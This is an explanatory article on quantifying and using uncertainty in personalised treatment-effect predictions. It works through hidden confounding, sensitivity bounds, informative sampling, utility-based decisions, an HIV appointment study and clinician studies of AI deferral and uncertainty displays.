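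Neither Lutsker and colleagues nor Lyu and colleagues report, in the main text of their papers, how often prediction intervals contained trial participants' outcomes. Lutsker and colleagues seem to have had the necessary data, since HealthFormer outputs a full distribution and they had measurements from 200 participants in a six-month nutrition trial that they had kept out of training. Instead, they reported the correlation between predicted and observed changes, which does not depend on the width of the intervals. The average correlation was 0.64 when the model received measurements taken during the trial, but 0.39 when it received only those from the start, which are all a doctor would have when choosing a treatment.

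## What uncertainty does the posterior leave out?

A posterior describes the uncertainty that remains after using the records, but only if the model and its assumptions are right. If they are wrong, more records can make a wrong answer look more certain.

Suppose half the patients with some infection are severely ill, but nobody records severity. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. The drug does nothing: 40% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones die, with or without it. Of the treated patients, 80% are severe, so the records show a death rate among them of

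$$0.8\times40\%+0.2\times10\%=34\%.$$

By the same arithmetic, the rate without treatment is 16%. If doctors treated everybody or nobody, it would be 25%. A Bayesian model with a weak prior would estimate the drug's effect on deaths like this:

| Patients in each group | Estimated effect (percentage points) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +18 | 6 to 30 |
| 10,000 | +18 | 17 to 19 |
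| 1,000,000 | +18 | 17.9 to 18.1 |

The true effect here is zero, but even a drug that saved lives could look harmful. If it cut the death rate by a quarter in both kinds of patient, treating everybody instead of nobody would lower the overall death rate by about 6 percentage points. Yet 25.5% of the treated patients in the records would have died, compared with 16% of the untreated.

An unrecorded factor causes this bias only if it affects both treatment and outcome. *Apprentissage de la causalité pour les données longitudinales* (EL Bouchattaoui, 2025) presents a model for unrecorded factors that affect only the outcome. If severity affected only the outcome, both groups would have a 25% death rate and the comparison would be fair. Severity would only add to the uncertainty about the outcome.

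A comparison with a trial may reveal the problem, as it did for blood-pressure drugs in New Zealand. An apparent effect on something the drug cannot influence, such as a test taken before the first dose, may also reveal it. The best remedy is to record severity, because death rates are the same with and without the drug among both severe and mild patients.

Earlier measurements can sometimes substitute for the missing factor. *Balanced Twins* (2026) learns a summary of each person's pre-treatment outcomes, assuming that hidden confounders can be inferred from them. This could work for severity if severely ill patients already had faster heartbeats, for example, but it would not help if the doctor's judgement was based on how the patient looked that morning.

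### Too few comparable patients

Poor overlap is easier to detect, but the posterior does not always become wider where comparable patients are missing.

Suppose a hospital always starts dialysis when creatinine is above 3. It has records of 1,000 untreated patients at each of the levels 1, 2 and 3, of whom 5%, 10% and 15% died. A straight line through these rates predicts a 30% risk for an untreated patient at level 6, with a 95% credible interval of about 24% to 36%. A curve with risks of 5.5%, 9.5% and 15.5% at the three recorded levels fits almost as well, but it predicts 45.5% at level 6. The interval excludes 45.5% because the model allows only straight lines. With a more flexible model, the prediction at level 6 would depend heavily on the prior.

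Flexible networks tend to disagree with one another where they have little data. *Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models* (Jesson, Shalit and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this disagreement could identify unreliable predictions. It added dropout to several networks that estimate treatment effects and withheld the predictions with the most parameter uncertainty. The usual alternative is to withhold a prediction when the patient's estimated probability of treatment is close to 0 or 1.

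In one test, images of handwritten digits took the place of patients. The treatment helped even digits and harmed odd ones. Every image of a two was treated, so there was no data on how twos would do without treatment. Half of all the images were nines, and although only one in nine of these was treated, there were still twice as many treated nines as treated examples of most other digits. The usual rule began to discard nines, even though their effects should be the easiest to estimate. Withholding recommendations when parameter uncertainty was high led to far fewer wrong recommendations than the usual rule did.

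The other three tests used simulated outcomes. Two were based on records from a US programme for premature infants, and the third was based on data from a 2016 contest. The table gives the typical error in the estimated effects that remained, for a pair of networks, one trained on treated cases and the other on untreated cases.

| Data | Share withheld | Withheld at random | Withheld by probability of treatment | Withheld by parameter uncertainty |
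|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infants | 10% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Infants, no unmarried mothers in training | 50% | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 2016 contest | 10% | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Parameter uncertainty gave the lowest error for all six kinds of model compared, including BART. This is good evidence that parameter uncertainty can rank predictions by reliability, even when estimated with a crude approximation such as dropout. But the experiments did not test whether the intervals were wide enough, and they assumed no hidden confounding. A sensible precaution is to report, next to each interval, how many similar patients received the treatment.

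### A wrong model, or a wrong calculation

A model can also be wrong where data are plentiful. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 mmHg on average at a medium dose but has no effect at a low or high dose, and that outcomes at each dose have a standard deviation of 10 mmHg. A straight line fitted to 10,000 patients per dose predicts a reduction of 3.3 mmHg at every dose. Its 95% credible interval for the average reduction at the medium dose is 3.2 to 3.5 mmHg, which excludes the true value of 10.

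Checking coverage would hardly reveal this error. The model treats the differences between doses as random variation, so its prediction intervals are slightly too wide. They contain 93% of outcomes at the medium dose, 96% at the other two and 95% overall. Comparing the average prediction with the average outcome at each dose would make the error obvious. A more flexible model or a prior that allowed for several shapes of response would correct it.

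Sometimes the model is right but the algorithm approximates its posterior badly. Suppose two parameters have a true posterior that is normal with a correlation of 0.9. Variational inference with independent normal distributions gives each parameter only 44% of its true standard deviation, which is the standard deviation it would have if the other parameter were known. A nominal 95% interval then has about a 61% true posterior probability of containing the parameter. If a prediction depends on the sum of the two parameters, its standard deviation is too small by a factor of more than three.

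Researchers can detect this by simulating data with known parameters drawn from the prior, fitting the model, and counting how often its credible intervals contain the true values. They can also compare the approximation with Markov chain Monte Carlo on a smaller version of the problem. Hess and colleagues note that this slower method scales poorly to large numbers of parameters, so researchers may not be able to check the full network this way.

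### Measurements that depend on illness

Sick patients have more tests, so the records contain a disproportionate share of poor results. Suppose 80 of a clinic's 100 patients had a good lung test last month and 20 had a poor one. This month the clinic tests 20 patients from the first group, whose lung capacity is 70% of normal, and all 20 from the second, whose capacity is 50%. The average of the 40 results is 60%, but the average for all 100 patients is 66%.

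As in the earlier checks of coverage, inverse-probability weights correct this:

$$\frac{20\times4\times70\%+20\times1\times50\%}{100}=66\%.$$

A model that includes last month's result could predict 70% and 50% without weights. The weights matter when a model is too simple, or has too little data, to fit every kind of patient well, because without them it will fit frequently tested patients best.

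Vanderschueren, Curth and colleagues (2023), in *Accounting For Informative Sampling When Learning to Forecast Treatment Outcomes Over Time*, applied this idea to TE-CDE, the continuous-time network of Seedat and colleagues. Their version also predicts how likely a measurement is at each time, and it uses the inverse as a weight in training. They tested it on simulated lung tumours, with 200 training patients and randomly assigned treatments. The chance of a measurement at time $t$ was

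$$\lambda(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(\bar D/13-1/2)}},$$

where $\bar D$ is the tumour's average diameter in centimetres over the previous 15 days. If $\gamma=0$, the chance is 50% whatever the size. If $\gamma=6$, it is 18% for a diameter of 3.25 cm and 82% for 9.75 cm.

The unweighted network's errors grew as $\gamma$ rose. A version that learned the weights and outcomes together had the lowest errors overall. A version that learned the weights first, in a separate network, usually had lower errors than the unweighted network, but not when measurements became scarce. It also performed poorly at the highest values of $\gamma$ because a few rarely measured patients received very large weights. When the timing depended on characteristics unrelated to the tumour, weighting did not help and may have added a little noise.

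These results are for point predictions, so they do not show how much the weights would improve an interval. Hess and colleagues have also applied the method to their Bayesian network.

Analysts can first check whether recorded signs of illness predict when the next test takes place. If they do, weighting may help. But if unrecorded symptoms prompt the visits, the weights will be wrong, and Vanderschueren and colleagues say that consistent forecasts are then impossible without further assumptions.

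### Changes after training

A hospital may start treating different patients, or the same patients in a different way. The experiment that left unmarried mothers out of the training data tested the first kind of change. Unmarried mothers made up half the test cases, and parameter uncertainty helped to find the unreliable predictions. This was possible because married and unmarried mothers also differed in other recorded characteristics, from which marital status could be predicted correctly 75% of the time.

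Changes that don't affect patients' recorded histories are harder to notice. Suppose a model learned from 100,000 patients that an operation has a 20% death rate, with a credible interval of 19.8% to 20.2%. A new technique then reduces the rate to 15%. The new patients' recorded histories look like the old ones, so the interval doesn't change. The model predicts 80 deaths among the next 400 patients, with a standard deviation of 8, so if only 60 die, the hospital has good reason to suspect a change.

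Adding these 400 patients to the training data would barely help, because the estimate would still be 19.98%. The hospital has to give the old records less weight. If they were weighted as only 1,000 patients, the estimate would move to 18.6% and keep falling as more results arrived. Reducing their weight further would make the estimate adjust faster, but also make it noisier when nothing has changed.

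With hidden confounding, a model can also suddenly look wrong because doctors have changed how they choose treatments. In the opening case, if doctors began to treat severe and mild patients equally often, deaths among the treated would fall from 34% to 25%, even though the drug had not changed.

### How strong would the hidden confounding have to be?

*Sensitivity analysis* replaces the assumption of no unmeasured confounding with a limit on how strong the confounding could be. A common version, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, limits how far an unrecorded factor $U$ can change the odds of treatment for patients with the same history:

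$$\frac1\Lambda\;\le\;\frac{P(A=1\mid H,U)\,/\,P(A=0\mid H,U)}{P(A=1\mid H)\,/\,P(A=0\mid H)}\;\le\;\Lambda.$$

If $\Lambda=1$, there is no hidden confounding. In the opening case, half of all patients receive the drug, so the overall odds of receiving it are 1. The odds are 4 for severe patients and 1/4 for mild ones, so the true $\Lambda$ is 4.

An analyst who has never heard of severity can try different values. Take $\Lambda=2$. Of the treated patients, 34% died, and the question is how many of the *untreated* would have died on the drug. By Bayes' rule, the limit on the odds means that their death rate must be between half and twice 34%. Their survival rate must also be at least half of 66%, so at most 67% would have died. The possible range is therefore 17% to 67%. Averaging with the treated half gives 25.5% to 50.5% for everybody on the drug. The same reasoning gives 12% to 24% for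 everybody off it. Subtracting the highest untreated rate from the lowest treated one, and the lowest from the highest, gives the possible effects:

| Limit $\Lambda$ | Deaths if all are treated | Deaths if none are treated | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 16% | +18 |
| 1.5 | 28–43% | 13–20% | +8 to +29 |
| 2 | 26–51% | 12–24% | +1.5 to +38.5 |
| 4 | 21–59% | 10–40% | −19 to +49 |

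The range first includes zero at $\Lambda\approx2.1$. So the drug could be harmless if some unrecorded factor made treatment about 68% likely for some patients and 32% likely for others. A doctor who knows how colleagues prescribe might find that plausible, but an analyst who chose $\Lambda=1.5$ would still wrongly conclude that the drug is harmful.

*B-Learner* (Oprescu, Dorn and colleagues, 2023) mentions two ways to choose the limit. One is to leave out a recorded variable, see how much the odds of treatment shift, and ask whether anything missing from the records could matter as much. The other is to find the value at which the conclusion changes, 2.1 in this case, and judge whether confounding that strong is believable.

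A Bayesian can instead put a prior on the bias. In the opening case, the bias is the difference in the share of severe patients between the two groups, times the additional risk from being severe:

$$(80\%-20\%)\times(40\%-10\%)=18\text{ points}.$$

Suppose clinicians judge that unrecorded severity adds about 10 points, with a standard deviation of 6. With 10,000 patients in each group, the estimated effect becomes 8 points, and its 95% interval runs from about −4 to 20. A million patients per group would give the same interval to the nearest point, because almost all of its width comes from the clinicians' prior.

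Trials can inform such a prior. For blood-pressure drugs, the relative risk estimated from the New Zealand records was about 1.6 times the estimate from trials. That ratio might be a starting point for a similar drug in the same records, but the prior should be wide because the estimate from the records was imprecise.

*Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (Javurek, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) argues against reporting a distribution of this kind. As with the chance of individual benefit, the data can determine only the two ends of the range, and the distribution between them comes from the prior. The paper's prior-fitted network therefore predicts the two ends, with uncertainty about each. It is far faster than solving a new optimisation problem for every patient and every limit, so analysts could routinely try many limits. The objection seems less serious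 when the prior summarises real knowledge, as long as readers can see how much of the answer depends on the prior.

### Ranges for individual patients

The ranges in the table treat the recorded death rates as exact. Jesson, Mindermann and colleagues (2021) add parameter uncertainty in *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding*. They draw many sets of parameters, calculate the lowest and highest possible effect for each, and extend the average range by two standard deviations at each end. In the opening case with $\Lambda=2$, this gives a range of about −2.6 to 41.3 points with 1,000 patients in each group and 0.2 to 39.4 with 10,000. More data would narrow the range further, but not beyond 1.5 to 38.5.

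The paper calls its limit $\Gamma$ and defines it slightly differently, by how much the odds of treatment vary with the patient's *potential outcome*. In the opening case, patients who would die on the drug are mostly but not all severe, so their odds of treatment are 2.1 rather than 4. With $\Gamma=2.1$, the range is 0 to 40 points, and the true effect is exactly at one end of it. A doctor who is asked for a plausible limit therefore needs to know which definition applies.

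To test the method, Jesson and colleagues hid one variable in the premature-infant data. They then withheld recommendations for the infants for whom it would take the least confounding to make the range include zero. This reduced wrong recommendations more than ranking infants by parameter uncertainty alone or confounding alone.

They also measured the cost of assuming the wrong limit. In a simple simulation with 1,000 training cases, a rule recommended treatment only if the whole range favoured it. The table shows how far the results fell short of the best possible policy (the squared difference, times 100):

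| True limit | Assumed 1.6 | Assumed 2.7 | Assumed 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 2.7 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 4.5 | 3.99 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

Assuming far too little confounding was about ten times as harmful as assuming far too much. This favours wide ranges, but the result depends on the default of not treating. If untreated patients did very badly, excessive caution would do more harm.

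Oprescu and colleagues' method, the B-Learner, produces such ranges with any kind of prediction model. A range is *valid* if it contains every effect compatible with the records and the limit, and *sharp* if it also contains no other effects. Some earlier methods gave valid ranges that were wider than necessary. If the B-Learner's estimates of the outcome's quantiles are wrong, its ranges become too wide but remain valid on average in large samples, provided that its estimates of either the treatment probabilities or certain averages of the outcome are right.

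The B-Learner's real-data example is financial. Earlier analyses had found that eligibility for a workplace pension plan made Americans considerably wealthier. For the 9,915 people in the data, the B-Learner's lower bounds on this effect were mostly positive when $\Lambda$ was small, but about half were negative at $\Lambda\approx1.8$. Confounding of that strength is conceivable, since people who want to save may choose employers with good pension plans.

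### Several decisions

When a patient receives a sequence of treatments, unrecorded factors can affect every treatment decision. Tan (2023), in *Sensitivity models and bounds under sequential unmeasured confounding in longitudinal studies*, sets a separate limit on how strongly they can affect each one. Tan discusses one earlier method that excluded hidden factors that change over time, and another that left out constraints that the data impose. Tan's bounds are for a population's average outcome, so they would need further work before they could describe one patient.

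The ranges widen quickly. Suppose 10% of the patients who followed a plan throughout died, half of those still on the plan left it at each decision, and there are no other measurements. With a limit of 1.5 at every decision, the death rate if everybody had followed the plan could be:

| Decisions | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 13% |
| 2 | 7% | 16% |
| 5 | 4% | 31% |

Other work extends the bounds. *When Treatments Spill Over* (2026) limits the hidden bias at each decision when one unit's treatment can affect its neighbours. *Assessing the robustness of heterogeneous treatment effects in survival analysis* (2025) covers patients who leave a study for reasons related to their prognosis, and adds a version for hidden confounding in health records.

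### Are the ranges too wide to use?

A range from 19 percentage points fewer deaths to 49 more is too wide to guide the choice of treatment. It is this wide partly because it allows for the worst case, in which the hidden factor predicts death almost perfectly. Severity predicts death less well, since most severely ill patients survive.

Knowledge about the outcome can therefore narrow the range a great deal. If clinicians are sure that no unrecorded factor raises the death rate by more than 15 points, then even a complete imbalance, with every treated patient severe and every untreated one mild, would explain only 15 of the 18 points. At least 3 points of harm would remain. (This assumes that the factor raises the risk equally with and without the drug.)

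Even without such knowledge, it is useful to know the value of $\Lambda$ at which a conclusion about a single decision changes. A benefit that remains at $\Lambda = 5$ deserves more trust than one that disappears at $\Lambda = 1.2$, and a posterior interval alone does not show this difference. The objection is stronger for plans with many decisions, because modest confounding at each step soon makes almost any result possible.

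In the opening case, the interval's width fairly describes what the records can show. More records of the same kind would not narrow it, but a randomised trial would. A trial with 1,000 patients in each arm would give a 95% interval extending about 4 points either side of the estimate. That interval would usually include the true effect of zero, which the interval from two million ordinary records excludes.

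## How should doctors and patients use the distribution?

A predicted distribution does not favour any treatment until somebody decides which outcomes matter and how much. Two patients with the same distribution can therefore reasonably choose different plans. A doctor and patient can get from the distribution to a choice in five steps:

1. Name the outcomes that matter to the patient.
2. Give each outcome a utility, a number for how good or bad it would be for this patient.
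3. For each plan, average the utility over the predicted distribution.
4. Compare the averages.
5. Decide whether to act on the comparison, find out more first, or defer, which means leaving the choice to the clinician without the model's prediction.

### Stairs and a tremor

Suppose the woman with the lung disease lives on the third floor of a building without a lift. She wants to be able to climb the stairs a year from now, and she has heard that the blue drug can cause a tremor. She cares about both, so she needs a prediction that covers her risk of tremor as well as her lung capacity.

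A patient gives 100 points to climbing the stairs without a tremor and 0 to being unable to climb them. To value climbing them with a tremor, her doctor can ask what risk of becoming unable to climb the stairs she would accept to get rid of the tremor. If she would accept at most 10%, climbing the stairs with a tremor is worth 90 points.

| Outcome after a year | Utility | Blue plan | Green plan |
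|---|---|---|---|
| Can climb the stairs, no tremor | 100 | 56% | 74% |
| Can climb the stairs, tremor | 90 | 30% | 6% |
| Cannot climb the stairs | 0 | 14% | 20% |
| Expected utility | | 83.0 | 79.4 |

The blue plan is better for her. If she repaired watches for a living, a tremor might lower her score by 50 points, and the green plan would be better, with 77 points to the blue plan's 71. The plans are equally good when a tremor lowers her score by 25 points, so she only has to know whether a tremor would be worse than that.

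With $S$ simulated outcomes for each plan, step 3 is

$$\bar U(a)=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}u\big(Y_s[a]\big).$$

As with yes-or-no outcomes, a wide interval alone isn't a reason to reject the plan with the higher average, though it may be worth finding out more before choosing.

*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), a paper on language models in medicine, distinguishes asking for more information about the patient from transferring the case to a clinician.

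Deferring does not remove the need to choose. If $U_c$ is the expected utility of the plan the clinician would pick unaided, and $d$ is the cost of any delay, deferring is better only when

$$U_c-d>\max_a\bar U(a).$$

A wide interval does not establish this, because the clinician may have treated even fewer such patients than the records contain.

### When should an HIV patient come back?

*Bayesian Counterfactual Prediction Models for HIV Care Retention* (Oganisian, Hogan and colleagues, 2024) applies most of this procedure to the simple decision of how soon to ask a new HIV patient to return. Long gaps in care can delay treatment and may lead to drug resistance. The paper uses the records of 11,011 adults who enrolled at four clinics in western Kenya between 2014 and 2023. At the first visit, clinicians asked 80% of them to return in two weeks, 17% in four and 3% in eight.

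The main outcome was whether patients returned no more than 90 days after the appointment. Kenya's health ministry counts patients who miss that limit as lost to follow-up. A simple comparison of the three intervals could mislead, because healthier patients may get later appointments and also be more likely to keep them.

The model describes the rate at which patients return or die, $w$ weeks after the visit:

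$$\lambda_k(w)=\mu_{kz}(w)\,e^{x^\top\beta_{kz}}.$$

Here $k$ is the type of event, $x$ contains the patient's characteristics, and $\mu_{kz}$ is a baseline rate for the patient's group $z$. The baseline can rise sharply around the appointment date, when most patients return. Its prior makes the rates in neighbouring periods similar, which keeps the estimates stable when few patients remain. Patients who die count as not returning. Those who transfer elsewhere contribute information until they transfer, whereas many earlier studies dropped them or assumed that they never came back.

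Two-thirds of the patients had neither a CD4 count nor a viral load on record, and only 23 had both. Oganisian and colleagues fitted a separate model for each combination of clinic, return interval and available tests, without filling in the missing results. They argue that a clinician cannot have based an appointment on the result of a test that nobody ran, so the missing result cannot confound the comparison. This is convincing for tests, but it does not cover things the clinician knew and did not record, such as how far the patient had to travel.

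Splitting the records this way also makes some groups tiny. There are 48 combinations, and the 23 patients with both tests fall into 12 of them. Only 303 patients in the whole data set had an eight-week appointment.

To compare the intervals for one patient, the computer uses the Bayesian g-formula to calculate the probability of returning in time under each interval for every posterior draw. The share of draws in which an interval has the highest probability is the posterior probability that it is best for patients with this history.

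In simulations with 500 training patients, when all measurements were available and about 20% of patients left follow-up early, the model picked the truly best interval for 79% of patients and BART for 57%. When many measurements were missing and 40% left early, the model picked it for 52% and BART for 35%. Guessing would pick it for 33%. BART was at a disadvantage because Oganisian and colleagues coded everyone who left early as not retained, to imitate common practice. In the Kenyan records, where only about 1% left early, the two models made similar predictions.

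The best interval can depend on what counts as success. For one patient, an eight-week appointment gave the highest chance of avoiding loss to follow-up but the lowest chance of returning within a week of the appointment. Oganisian and colleagues suggest weighting several such outcomes. Suppose an eight-week appointment gives a 50% chance of returning within a week and a 90% chance of returning within 90 days, while a two-week appointment gives chances of 65% and 84%. The two-week appointment is then better if returning within a week gets more than about 29% of the weight.

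The 90-day rule also sets a later deadline for patients given longer appointment intervals. A patient with a two-week appointment counts as lost about 15 weeks after the first visit, and one with an eight-week appointment after about 21 weeks. A patient who would return at 18 weeks either way therefore counts as lost if given the two-week appointment but retained if given the eight-week one. A utility based on the length of the gap in care, or on the patient's later health, would avoid this.

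### The chance of being best

Oganisian and colleagues recommend the interval with the highest posterior probability of being best. That can be the wrong choice, as five invented draws of the retention probability show:

| Draw | Two weeks | Four weeks | Eight weeks | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% | 82% | Eight |
| 2 | 81% | 80% | 83% | Eight |
| 3 | 79% | 78% | 81% | Eight |
| 4 | 80% | 81% | 60% | Four |
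| 5 | 82% | 80% | 64% | Two |
| Average | 80.4% | 79.6% | 74.0% | |

Eight weeks has a 60% probability of being best but the lowest average retention, because it is only slightly better than the other options when it is best and much worse when it isn't. This can easily happen when there is little data on an option. A clinic that wants to retain as many patients as possible should choose two weeks.

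With a very large data set, by contrast, a plan may have a 99% probability of being best but an advantage of only 0.1 percentage points, which would not justify an extra trip to the clinic.

The same distinction matters when appointments are scarce. Oganisian and colleagues suggest giving the last four-week slot to the patient for whom four weeks is most certainly best. But suppose one patient has a 95% probability of doing best with that slot and would gain 1 point of retention on average, while another has a 60% probability and would gain 8 points. The second patient should get it. (Neither probability is the chance that the individual patient benefits, which the records cannot determine.)

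Some methods give only the probability that a treatment is best. *Bayesian Outcome Weighted Learning* (Yazzourh and Freeman, 2024) estimates a treatment rule directly from randomised trial data. The method penalises a rule for recommending a different treatment from the one a patient received, and the penalty is larger if that patient did well. It gives a probability for each recommendation without modelling the outcome, so errors in an outcome model cannot affect it. But doctors cannot see from it how much better the recommended treatment is, and patients cannot apply their own utilities afterwards.

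The probability also depends on the units of the outcome, because the method treats the penalty as if it were a log-likelihood and the penalty is proportional to the outcome. Measuring survival in months instead of years would have the same effect as adding 11 copies of every patient, so the recommendations would look more certain. Analysts would have to fix the scale of the outcome in advance and check the resulting probabilities.

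### Intervals that cross a threshold

A simpler policy is to act if a patient's whole interval lies on one side of a treatment threshold and to ask for human review otherwise.

Fanconi, de Hond and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to predictive uncertainty in chemotherapy patients*, tried this policy on the records of 8,439 people starting chemotherapy, 15.5% of whom needed emergency or hospital care within 30 days. Their best Bayesian model ranked patients by risk as well as a standard model did (0.807 against 0.806, where 1 is perfect). They set the threshold at 16%, about the average risk. For 28% of patients, the threshold was within one standard deviation of the prediction, so the model could not classify them automatically. Using 95% credible intervals instead raised this share to 46%.

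The amount of human review depends heavily on the developers' choices. Across the thresholds and intervals that Fanconi and colleagues tried, the model could classify from 28% to 93% of patients. The average risk, 16%, is also an arbitrary threshold. Using it implies that helping one patient who would otherwise need emergency care justifies about five unnecessary interventions. The threshold might need to be lower for a phone call and higher for an intervention that takes up a hospital bed.

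The uncertainty differed by race. The median standard deviation of the predicted risk was 6.5 percentage points for Black patients, 4.6 for Asian patients and 3.9 for White patients. Fanconi and colleagues suggest that the figure for Black patients may be higher because only 233 of the patients were Black.

Part of the difference may instead arise because the same uncertainty about the log-odds produces a wider interval, in percentage points, when the risk is nearer to 50%. In these records, 22% of Black patients needed emergency or hospital care, compared with 14% of White patients. If everybody had their group's average risk, the difference in risk alone would make the standard deviation about 1.4 times as large for Black patients. The actual ratio was 1.7. More records from Black patients would help reduce the remainder, but not the part that comes from higher risk.

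### Who bears the cost of deferral?

Whatever the cause, a policy of reviewing uncertain cases would affect these groups differently. If two patients each have a predicted risk of 22%, one might have a standard deviation of 3.9 points and the other 6.5. The first patient's range is 18% to 26%, so the recommendation is to help at once. The second patient's range is 15.5% to 28.5%, which includes the threshold, so this patient waits for a review, even though both have the same expected benefit from early help.

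The Kenyan study raises a similar problem. Oganisian and colleagues suggest that clinics with few staff should first contact patients whose probability of returning is low and fairly certain, and later those whose probability is equally low but less certain. The second group will often have unusual records, so the same kinds of patient could repeatedly miss out. If a reminder would help both groups equally, a wider interval is no reason to contact a patient later. Clinics would do better to predict how much a reminder raises each patient's chance of returning.

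Deferral can also change how clinicians treat the patients they get back. Evaluations usually assume that a clinician who knows that the model has withheld a prediction will decide as if there were no model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this on 259 US clinicians. Each one read nine real cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether to give antibiotics, diuretics or steroids. The first three cases had no AI predictions. For the other six, one randomly chosen group of clinicians saw all the model's predictions. The other group saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. These are the results for the conditions on which the model was wrong, plus a few on which it was right but still deferred:

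| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed a treatment the patient needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Gave a treatment the patient did not need | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the additional unnecessary treatments but not the additional missed ones. When the AI deferred, clinicians missed 11 more of every 100 needed treatments than they did with no AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians read the deferral message as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though all had confirmed that it did not mean this. In an exploratory comparison, the rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had.

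The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain some of the change. But the experiment gave deferral an unrealistic advantage because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. About 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong. A model that defers according to its own uncertainty would withhold many more correct predictions.

A hospital that uses deferral should therefore count errors among deferred patients when it measures the system's performance. It should also compare waiting times and missed treatments across patient groups. Showing the distribution with a note that few similar patients are on record may be safer than hiding it, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test this.

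### What clinicians do with an interval

Showing uncertainty has had mixed effects on clinicians' decisions. The most informative experiment, by Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, asked 30 pharmacists to check whether pictures of pills matched a prescription. Each pharmacist did 100 checks alone and 100 with a neural network's advice, which was wrong 21% of the time. Half of them also saw a histogram of 50 predictions from Monte Carlo dropout. Working alone, pharmacists caught 81.2% of wrong drugs and accepted 94.6% of correct ones. With advice, they made the right decision this often:

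| Advice | Without uncertainty | With uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly reject a wrong drug | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Rightly accept a correct drug | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Wrongly accept a wrong drug | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Wrongly reject a correct drug | 81.2% | 86.2% |

The histogram seemed to protect pharmacists against bad advice, but the evidence for this in the third row is very weak. Each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so the difference is 25 right decisions out of 30 against 23. Across all the checks, pharmacists who saw the histogram were right slightly less often (93.1% against 94.2%) because they rejected more correct drugs.

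Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common errors are. Lester and colleagues cite an error rate of 1.5% in real pharmacies. At that rate, the figures in the table imply that in 10,000 prescriptions with good advice, the histogram would help pharmacists catch about 6 more wrong drugs and lead them to reject about 500 more correct ones. Rechecking a bottle of pills takes little effort, so the histogram could still be worthwhile for dangerous drugs.

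In a smaller study, *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts judged a model's classifications of blood cells with an uncertainty score beside each one. They still agreed with wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses. Nobody did the task without the scores, so the scores may have helped.

Other studies measured opinions instead of decisions. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025), 42 nurses found simple prediction intervals unclear and of little clinical value. They preferred narrower intervals from conformal prediction, and one wanted to see evidence of past success. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that showing a forecast's uncertainty made users less confident in their decisions, and that adding the forecast's past performance did not restore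 their confidence. Lower confidence may be appropriate if the forecast really is uncertain.

None of these experiments had doctors choose between treatments using a predicted distribution for each. A planned UCSF study, *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*, comes a little closer. It will give about 100 clinicians eight invented cases of chest pain or breathlessness, with or without 95% intervals around an AI's predicted probabilities. Half the predictions will be deliberately misleading. The main outcome is diagnostic accuracy, but participants will also rank tests and treatments. Its registry entry lists the study as not yet recruiting.

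### What to tell patients

Patient groups consulted by Riley and colleagues generally wanted to know how uncertain their own predictions were. One member of a group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant's estimate of a "70% chance of survival" and wondered how reliable it could have been. This person said that knowing the interval might have changed the choice of treatment and would have let the family weigh the treatment's benefits against its side effects. The same person accepted that some patients would not want the information, especially if only one treatment was available. The people consulted had volunteered to advise researchers, so other patients may feel differently.

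Riley and colleagues cite concerns that talking about uncertainty could make patients more anxious and reduce their trust in doctors. An international group that sets standards for patient decision aids warns that such uncertainty can be distressing and hard to understand. A research review concluded that reactions may depend on the person and on how the doctor presents the information. When a prediction is precise, though, saying so may increase a patient's trust.

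Doctors can sensibly start with the outcomes and offer further detail. The doctor of the woman with the lung disease could say that about 86 of 100 people with records like hers would be able to climb the stairs after a year on the blue drug. If the woman asks how reliable that figure is, the doctor could give its credible interval, perhaps 80 to 91, and should add that this range assumes the model is right. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) argues that much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of model and from differences between populations, which larger data sets do not remove. It concludes that predictions should inform a shared decision, not dictate it.

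### Reporting standards and regulation

Current standards focus on a model's overall accuracy. Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for reporting clinical prediction models, developers should report performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups. These intervals describe the model's average performance, not the uncertainty of one patient's prediction. Developers should also give enough detail for others to use the model, but a single fitted equation can meet this requirement, and nobody can recover a posterior from it. Riley and colleagues want developers to release more, such as all their bootstrap models or the covariance matrix of the parameters.

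The EU AI Act classes AI in many medical devices as high-risk. It requires providers to state the system's accuracy and to help users interpret its output. The people who oversee the system must be able to override it and be aware of the danger of relying on it too much. The Act does not specifically require an interval for each prediction, and as of late 2026 its high-risk rules do not yet apply to medical devices.

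In the United States, some decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration's advisory guidance on this exemption focuses on explaining the software's data and logic. A predicted distribution could help clinicians in this review, but the exemption does not require one.

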